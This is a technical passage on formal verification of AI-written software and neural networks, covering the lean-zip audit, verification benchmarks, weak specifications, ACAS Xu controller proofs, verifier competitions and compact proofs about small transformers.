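The agents that verified libsignal and the 123 libraries had to work with code that people had already written. An AI that also writes the program can choose a design that suits the proof, and can change the program when the proof gets stuck. Claude wrote con-leche, the verified Lean kernel, this way. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which ten agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura wrote none of the code, though he told one stuck agent to read the documentation. The best-documented case is the compression library lean-zip, because an outsider later attacked it.

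### lean-zip

Kim Morrison, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, ran the lean-zip experiment in early 2026. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean with little guidance. De Moura describes the work in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude first wrote a simple, readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. By the end of February, Claude was also working on a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the simple one.

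With shortened names, the main theorem is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here, `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `h` is the assumption that `data` is smaller than one gibibyte. The last line means that decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original.

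The size limit comes from "fuel", not from compression itself. Fuel is a counter that goes down at every step and stops the function when it reaches zero, and it is a common way to prove in Lean that a function always finishes. Claude had to show that the fuel never runs out too early, and it chose a limit small enough for the proof to work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

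The theorem also leaves out things that matter more than very large files. It covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but a decompressor also has to handle files from other programs, including files that an attacker has damaged. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's output either. If lean-zip reversed the bytes after compressing and reversed them again before decompressing, the theorem would still hold, but other programs couldn't read the files. Passing zlib's tests is evidence against such a mistake. The theorem also places no limit on how much time or memory lean-zip uses.

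### The audit of lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he first deleted the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on the parts of lean-zip that compress data and read various file formats, executing the code about 105 million times. It also wrote 48 test files based on known weaknesses of zlib.

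They found no memory error in the verified code. This is a good result for a kind of software that has long had such errors, but the round-trip theorem explains only part of it. Lean normally prevents a program from reading past the end of an array, even if no one has proved anything about the program. The agent's tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they hardly tested whether lean-zip returns the right data.

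The audit did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra space for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, the largest number that fits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and anything larger wraps round to start again from zero. So if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, n + 24 becomes 23, and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more than that. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error because its header gave the size of the compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 had the bug, and a fix was awaiting approval.

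The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code requests as much memory as the archive's header specifies, without checking that amount against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header specifies several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) therefore makes the program run out of memory and stop. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service that accepts ZIP uploads. The standard unzip program checks the header first.

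This second bug did not contradict any theorem, because nobody had stated one about the archive reader. Gopinathan compares it to the bugs that Csmith found in CompCert's unverified front end. Someone who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" would not have known that the code that opens a downloaded ZIP file had no proof.

### A Python interpreter in Rust

Anthropic's October report, which described its library proofs, also covers a program that AI wrote from scratch, a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. The proof uses Verus, which is not a proof assistant based on type theory. The author adds a specification to the Rust code, along with hints such as loop invariants, and Verus turns these into logical formulas that Z3, an automated solver, tries to prove. No small kernel checks a step-by-step proof, so the trusted base includes Z3 and Verus's translation. De Moura, who co-created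 Z3 before he started Lean, also objects that such solvers give an AI little information about why a proof failed, and that a new version of a solver can reject a proof that the old one accepted.

Specifying what an interpreter should do is harder than specifying what a compression library should do. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that Python has no precise written definition. In practice, Python is whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does, and CPython consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large library. A proof about a new interpreter therefore needs a separate formal description of Python, which may itself be wrong. To look for differences, Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both CPython and the new interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences, in roughly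 850 programs, were known edge cases.

A comparison like this can expose a mistake in the formal description of Python, which the proof can't do. The proof shows only that the interpreter matches the description, so if the description is wrong, the interpreter is wrong in the same way.

### What the benchmarks ask for

People chose the projects above because they seemed suitable for AI, so benchmarks give a better idea of how often AI succeeds on tasks that someone else has set. A verified program consists of a specification, code and a proof, and benchmarks differ in which of these the AI has to write.

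| Benchmark | Problems | Verification system | What the AI writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | Dafny | Proof |
| Vericoding | 12,504 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Code and proof |
| CLEVER | 161 | Lean | All three parts |
| VERINA | 189 | Lean | All three parts |
| VeriContest | 946 | Verus | All three parts |

AI systems score highest on DafnyBench. It uses Dafny, a programming language that, like Verus, relies on an automated solver. The AI gets a finished program and its specification, and only has to add the hints that the solver needs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 725 of the 782 problems (92.7%) with a system that revises its work each time Dafny rejects it.

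Two of the benchmarks have only older scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that in 2025 models solved 82% of the vericoding problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On CLEVER, the best system in the original evaluation completed all three parts for one of the 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found no better published result under the original rules as of May 2026, but those rules allow only ten minutes per problem.

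*VeriContest* (May 2026) is more informative because it scores specifications, code and proofs separately. It reported that GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57% of the problems and correct code for 98%. When given the specification and code, the model wrote a valid proof for 14%. It got all three right for under 7%, which is close to the roughly 8% one would expect from multiplying the three rates if each part succeeded or failed independently.

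OpenAI has released stronger models since then, and in October researchers published *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). Proofs of whole compiled libraries are also much longer than the proofs in these benchmarks. So a 14% score for proofs is a poor guide to what agents can now do.

The 57% score for specifications is more worrying because an AI may get no signal that a specification is wrong, whereas the verifier rejects an invalid proof and the AI can try again. *VeriScale* (2026) replaced VERINA's tests with harder ones, and GPT-5.5's score fell by 11% of its original value for code and 24% for specifications. The original tests had therefore missed errors in many specifications.

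### Proofs of weak specifications

The main objection to letting AI write all three parts is that it can write a specification so weak that a wrong program satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

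Vempaty and colleagues tested how little might be proved about a program that counts as "verified". They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, using a prompt from an earlier study. On the HumanEval benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *ensures* clause, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had checked these programs only for properties such as whether they always stop. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an *ensures* clause that referred to anything defined in a separate specification.

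The experiment shows that a pipeline's reported 99% verification rate can be accurate even when most of its proofs have no bearing on whether the answers are right. It does not show that Claude was cheating, because the example in the prompt had no *ensures* clause either. The 1.9% figure does not estimate how many specifications were good, since an *ensures* clause can state a sensible requirement without referring to a separate file.

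The team's own system rejects any program whose *ensures* clauses never mention the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% in another. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain some failures.

Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which some AI-written Verus specifications accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones or left out assumptions about the input. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. In another of their examples, an AI described how servers elect a leader in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates programs running on many computers. The description put all the votes that a server receives into one set and kept old votes, which the real code overwrites. A valid proof about this description could therefore fail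 to hold for ZooKeeper itself.

### Checking what the AI was asked to prove

One answer to the objection is that people can review the specification, which is often far shorter than the program. The main theorem about lean-zip is only a few lines long, and a careful reader can work out most of what it leaves out. A formal description of Python is much longer, so it takes more work to review and reviewers are more likely to miss something.

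Keles doubts that review can keep up. He agrees that nobody has to read a machine-checked proof, but people still have to judge the definitions and models of the world, which is hard. People trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because experts had reviewed them and other researchers had built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, without a similar increase in the number of people who can examine it. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. For lean-zip, the property would be that decompression restores anything under one gibibyte that lean-zip compressed.

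Tests can replace some of the checking that reviewers do. For each problem, VeriContest includes altered cases that a correct specification must reject. In the largest-number example, a tester would offer 0 as the answer for 5, 3, 7, and the weak specification would wrongly accept it. Tests expose a weak specification only if someone thinks of a wrong answer that it accepts, as the drop in VERINA scores shows.

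If a working program already exists, testers can compare the formal description with it. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line. The agents ran each copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Tolmach and Klaus recommend such comparisons as a check that takes little effort, but they prefer translators that follow fixed rules. Correcting a mistaken rule fixes every program it affects, whereas correcting an AI translation fixes only that translation.

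Another answer is to use a specification that the AI did not invent. Claude's proof about zlib compression in the Linux kernel relied on the published standard RFC 1950. An AI can't weaken a public standard, although it can still mistranslate the English text into logic. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, a program that finds a name in an alphabetical list by looking at every entry in turn is easy to check by eye. An AI can then prove that a faster program, which repeatedly looks at the middle entry and discards half of the remaining list, always gives the same answer.

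Tolmach and Klaus regard weak specifications and unfaithful models as engineering problems that people can solve with enough care. Keles is also optimistic about verification, but thinks it has a limit that better tools won't remove. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, but no formula defines a good seat. One can still prove specific properties of an interface, such as that a button never disappears, but these proofs don't establish that the interface is good.

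Formal models of software can be useful even when nobody has established that they match the software accurately. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise part of the company's software and got 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). An engineer can confirm such a bug by running the real program, so a mistake in the model only wastes some time. Engineers have no similarly simple way to check a proof that the program has no bugs.

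## A learned controller: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

The proofs described so far concern programs made of instructions, each with a definite effect. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Nobody chose those numbers for a reason that a proof could use, so a proof about the network's behaviour has to work through the numbers themselves. A standard test case is the set of networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

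### Forty-five networks in place of a table

According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the developers of ACAS Xu had stored the best advice for a large number of possible encounters in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

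The networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a sum z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights and other parameters.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and angles vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a solver, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties for every input in a given region.

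| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
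| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| Three other properties of particular regions | 1 each | All proved |

The two false properties had different causes. One failed in 35 cases because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the specification was at fault. The other property failed on an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

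Each of the ten properties covers a single piece of advice at a single moment, so proving all ten does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A series of individually reasonable turns could still lead to one. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show whether following the advice prevents collisions.

### Why ReLU units are hard to reason about

A much smaller controller shows the difficulty. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that it always stays in that range. The controller outputs u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), and the next state is x + 0.5u. A person can simplify the formula to u = −x and see that each step halves x, but a program has to derive this from the individual ReLU units.

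The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which Flyspeck also used for its inequalities. If x is between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. So u is between −1 and 1, and the next state is between −1.5 and 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the state stays between −1 and 1. It comes from combining x = 1 with u = 1, although u is −1 when x is 1.

Splitting into two cases by the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and 1. Then u is between −1 and 0, and the next state is between −0.5 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the same calculation puts the next state between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges lie within −1 to 1, so the property is an invariant and always holds.

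Here one split settled both units, because both depend on x alone. In a larger network every unit may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of equally hard problems that no known method always solves quickly. Their proof builds such problems out of ReLU units. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network of such pieces can encode any list of "at least one of these" conditions, so deciding whether its output can reach a certain value means deciding whether all the conditions can hold at once.

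In practice most of the splits are unnecessary. Reluplex starts by treating the network as a system of linear equations and lets the units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the units one at a time, splitting on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. Even so, the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing. Z3 and another general-purpose solver solved none of eight simple questions about two of the networks within four hours, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

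Newer tools avoid many splits by using straight lines as bounds. If z is between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the small controller's output u is at most (1 − x)/2, so the next state is at most x + (1 − x)/4, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1. By symmetry the next state is at least −1, so the invariant holds without any split. With α = 1, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5, which is the exact range. Lines give tighter bounds than intervals here because they bound u as a function of x. The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α on a graphics processor, and splits only when the lines are too loose.

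### How large the networks can be

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a serious challenge for these tools, which researchers compare in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The questions included the property that Reluplex had failed to finish.

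α,β-CROWN won the competition, and its results on other networks show that size is only part of the difficulty.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

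VGG-16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked for it are narrower. Each covers slight changes to between one and all of the 150,528 pixel values in a single photograph, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the space of possible encounters. The claim that a network with 138 million parameters was verified is therefore true, but not very informative without the size of the input region covered.

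Some training methods are designed to make networks easier to verify, but the networks are usually less accurate. One such network classified 57% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 35% of the set, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under small changes to the pixels. Even for six networks trained this way, 5% of 60,000 questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

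The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers. It gave no incorrect results in the main part of the competition. This is good evidence that it works, but nobody has proved it or the other tools correct.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A network verifier is a large program, and most verifiers have no small kernel to catch their mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. The organisers count a claimed violation as incorrect if it comes without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 incorrect answers by this scoring, most probably because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems that its developers had designed to expose errors in verifiers.

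The scoring can also miss errors, because a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of those outputs violates it. This doesn't prove the property, and the tool's author says the answers are unsound, but the competition credited SobolBox with verifying 204 properties. Many of them are certainly true, since other tools proved them, but a user with only SobolBox's answers would not know which.

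Rounding can also make a network violate a property that has been proved about it. Proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but the networks run on floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and later subtracts it again. A theorem that this returns the input would be true in exact arithmetic. But the usual 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the real network turns an input of 1 into 0. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to refute robustness claims in 2020, according to *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026).

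Verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Their 2017 results are therefore not proofs by the standards of Lean or Rocq.

In the 2026 competition, tools contradicted each other on at least one of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, yet none lost any points. α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold, and two other tools refuted 17, for a total of 51. To allow for rounding, the rules give full points for a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but do not count it against a tool that claims a proof.

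### Computing the bounds in Lean

A proof assistant can most directly reduce the need to trust a verifier by doing the whole calculation itself. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, lets people define neural networks in Lean 4 much as they would in PyTorch, a common tool for training them. With Lean's dependent types, the type of an array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together. TorchLean can then calculate interval bounds and straight-line bounds for the same network that the user defined.

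On 30 questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits, bounding with intervals settled none and bounding with straight lines settled six. An outside solver that also optimised α settled 13, but TorchLean counts an outside result only after replaying its bounds in Lean. Even the six are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems, because the program that checked them used the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't verify.

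TorchLean has an alternative, a definition in Lean of what 32-bit arithmetic does to every bit, but it is slow to run. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage of the search for counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this definition, about 80,000 times as long. The proofs don't cover the code that runs networks on graphics processors. Some of that code adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the rounding.

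### Checking a solver's certificate

The solver can also do the hard search outside the proof assistant and give it a certificate to check. This is easy for a false property, because the certificate is a counterexample that anyone can run the network on. For a true property, the solver has to show that every case ends in a contradiction.

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, does this with the same kind of multipliers that Flyspeck used for its linear programs. To show that the small controller's next state y can't be 1.1 or more, the proof assumes that it can and splits on the sign of x. In both cases the units give u + x = 0, and the next state satisfies y − x − 0.5u = 0. Adding 0.5 times the first equation to the second gives y − 0.5x = 0. But y is at least 1.1 and x is at most 1, so y − 0.5x is at least 0.6, which is a contradiction. The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves,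 and each leaf contains the multipliers 0.5 and 1. Checking them doesn't depend on how Marabou found them. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a leaf has no solution.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first tests of this method. Checking the certificates exposed errors in Marabou, a tool that many people had already used. The checker rejected the multipliers at 77 leaves, although Marabou's final answers turned out to be correct.

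That checker was an unverified C++ program with rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one written in Imandra, a commercial theorem prover for programs in a subset of the language OCaml. The new checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower than the C++ version. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that valid multipliers rule out a solution. Their proof does not cover the whole checker, and it leaves out the part that makes sure the tree covers every case. Unlike Lean, Rocq and Agda, Imandra is not based on type theory, so its proofs are not programs whose types are the theorems.

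Large certificates are another obstacle, because a solver may record many unnecessary intermediate results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports removing between 37% and 82% of a proof on average, which shortened checking by 30% to 88%. The competition still doesn't require certificates for true properties, though Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

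### From the network to the closed loop

Both methods establish a property of the network alone. To show that a vehicle is safe, someone has to combine that property with a description of how the vehicle moves. Proof assistants are well suited to this step, because it is ordinary mathematics.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt and Kokke, 2024) introduces a specification language of the same name that connects the two parts. In the language's best-known example, a neural network must keep a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Suppose the road extends 3 units to either side of the centre, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network reads the sensor's previous value s and its current value s′, and outputs a change f in the car's sideways velocity. The network verifier has to prove only that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,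 then f + 2s′ − s is between −1.25 and 1.25.

The rest of the argument doesn't involve the network's weights. Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. The invariant is that p + v + w stays between −2 and 2.

1. The wind speed changes to w′, and the car moves to p′ = p + v + w′. Since the wind has changed by at most 1, p′ is between −3 and 3. The car is still on the road.
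2. The controller changes the velocity to v + f. The new value of the invariant's sum is p′ + v + f + w′, which equals f + 2p′ − p because v + w′ = p′ − p.
3. Replacing positions with sensor readings changes this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.75. The network's property limits f + 2s′ − s to 1.25 in size, so the new sum is at most 2 in size, and the invariant holds again.

A proof in Agda or Rocq follows the same steps and covers journeys of any length. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the same task without requiring engineers to use a particular proof assistant.

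Daggitt and Kokke mainly address what they call the embedding gap. The proof about the car deals with positions on the road, but a network usually takes rescaled inputs, for example between 0 and 1. If the person who writes the property for the network verifier rescales differently from the person who writes the Agda proof, both proofs can be valid but impossible to combine. In Vehicle, people write the property and the rescaling once, and the compiler translates them for the training software, the network verifier and the proof assistant. However, Agda takes the network verifier's result as a lemma without rechecking it, so the verifier and the translation become part of the trusted base.

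The crosswind example models time in steps, but real vehicles move continuously between a controller's decisions. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix programs with differential equations, can model this motion directly. Like Imandra, it isn't based on type theory. It uses differential dynamic logic, whose formulas can express what must hold after every possible run of such a system, and it checks proofs with its own small core.

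Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with a proof that certain actions are safe in certain situations, no matter what chooses them. In the example of the car and the wall, this would be the rule to brake when v² reaches 2bd. They then derive the property a network needs in order to choose only such actions, and use a network verifier to check whether the network has it. If the verifier succeeds, the controlled system is safe for unlimited time. They applied this method to networks for a system related to ACAS Xu, which avoids collisions by having aircraft climb or descend. In two scenarios they proved that the aircraft never collide, and in others they found the regions where the networks give unsafe advice. These results go well beyond the ten properties of 2017, none of which was about collisions.

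The first part of such a proof is useful even if the network fails. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses one set of proved safety conditions for a car on a highway in two ways. Engineers can try to prove that the network always meets the conditions, or they can run a monitor that overrides the network whenever it doesn't. The monitor works with a network of any size because nobody has to analyse the weights. But it needs a safe fallback action at every moment, and a car that brakes whenever its network makes a mistake may be safe but not very useful.

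### Controllers that come with a certificate

Finding the invariant is often the hardest part of a closed-loop proof. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions for a similar purpose. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Under mild conditions, if every step makes V smaller, the system settles towards the target. For the small controller, V(x) = x² works because each step halves x and so divides V by 4.

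People usually design these functions by hand, from their knowledge of the physics. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes methods for constructing them by computer. A neural network can serve as V, and nobody has to trust its training, because a verifier can check afterwards that V decreases everywhere in the chosen region. The competition had 80 questions of this kind about a controller for a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Two tools settled all 80 and proved 68.

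Work on checking such certificates in proof assistants is recent. TorchLean can check bounds on V and its rate of change in Lean. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a library of basic theorems and cites earlier results on stability in Rocq and Isabelle/HOL. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the certificates, and automated solvers and Lean check them.

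### What the theorems assume about the world

The quadrotor proofs also show that a theorem about a model may not hold for a real machine. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, and the proofs apply to this imitation. Whether they hold for the equations depends on how close the imitation is, and whether they hold for a real drone also depends on its weight, its battery and the wind. Similarly, the crosswind proof depends on its limit on changes in the wind, and the proof about the car and the wall depends on the braking rate.

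The proofs also rest on assumptions about the sensors. In the ACAS Xu properties, a condition such as "if the intruder is straight ahead" means that the network receives numbers describing an intruder straight ahead. If the drone's sensors miss the other aircraft, the drone may fly into it even though every theorem about the network remains true. The crosswind example handles this better by including a limit on the sensor's error, but somebody has to measure that limit, and it has to hold in rain and glare as well.

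ACAS Xu receives numbers with a clear physical meaning, whereas no formula defines which pixels show a pedestrian. Most benchmark proofs for vision networks therefore assume that a person has labelled a photograph correctly and show that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. In one benchmark on recognising indoor objects, the proofs cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

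A more ambitious approach uses one network to generate pictures and another to interpret them. In one benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws what a car's camera would see with another vehicle at that distance. The second network estimates the distance from the picture. The theorem is that this estimate is close to the true distance for all values of the five numbers within certain ranges. It covers infinitely many pictures without defining a vehicle in terms of pixels, but only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw a trailer lying on its side, the theorem doesn't cover how the second network will react to one.

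## Proofs about a trained transformer

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary is fixed and the length is limited, there are finitely many possible sequences, so in principle one can always prove how often the model gives the right answer by running it on every input and counting. This takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, for a vocabulary of 64 tokens and sequences of four, but 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs for a vocabulary of 100,000 and sequences of 1,000, which no computer could finish.

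A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs an argument about how the network works. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude's agents could take the argument from published papers. But training a network produces only a list of numbers, so someone first has to find out why those numbers work.

### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters and a simplified form of the design used in language models. Training used less than 2.5% of the possible four-number sequences, but on average the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

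The researchers then used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, to work out what the networks had learned. Each network gives every number in the sequence a weight, called attention, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. For the sequence 5, 17, 40, 9, almost all the attention goes to 40. The network then outputs the number that gets the most attention.

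Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and a general argument shows that the network's true accuracy is never below that percentage, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic the program does. They tried 102 strategies, including these four:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
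|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cheaper bounds on two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy relies on attention producing a weighted average. An average is most extreme when all the weight is on the most extreme item, so the worst sequences are repetitive ones. To show that the network is right about the sequence 5, 17, 40, 9, it is roughly enough to check sequences that end in 9 and otherwise contain only 40 and 5, or only 40 and 17. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the three numbers in such a sequence. The proof also assumes that the numbers come in the least favourable order, which is one reason it guarantees only 95.3%.

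The third strategy relies on the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The proof can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. If the two largest numbers in a sequence are too close together for this argument to work, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong, even though it is usually right.

Understanding the model can also improve a guarantee without extra computation. As with interval arithmetic, a bound is too loose if the calculation lets the same number take different values in two terms. Someone who knows that both terms depend mainly on that number can combine them before looking for the worst case. A version of this trick raised the third strategy's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

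### Why the guarantees get weaker

A network calculates its attention by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The rest looks like noise and has little effect. A proof can establish this by multiplying the matrices and measuring the noise in the product. Bounding the noise in each matrix separately takes less computation, but the bound must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

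For example, if 1,000 numbers are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size. But a proof that uses only the size of each number has to allow for a sum as large as 10.

Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 of the 17 million sequences unaccounted for, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. If the proof were about safety, the catastrophic cases could be among those 790,000. The proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so the calculation can give dangerous inputs more weight, but the guarantee may then be much lower.

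### Longer sequences

The main achievement of the 2024 work was to avoid exponential growth in computation as inputs get longer. When the researchers increased the input length from four numbers to 20, running every input would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The second strategy took less than two minutes and still guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

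The computation needed for that strategy grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 1,000, this suggests about 10²² operations, a few per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. So a proof may be possible even with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. But this estimate is for a single-layer network that only has to find the largest token. Nobody has a similar argument for a language model, which has many layers and does far more.

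### What a machine checked

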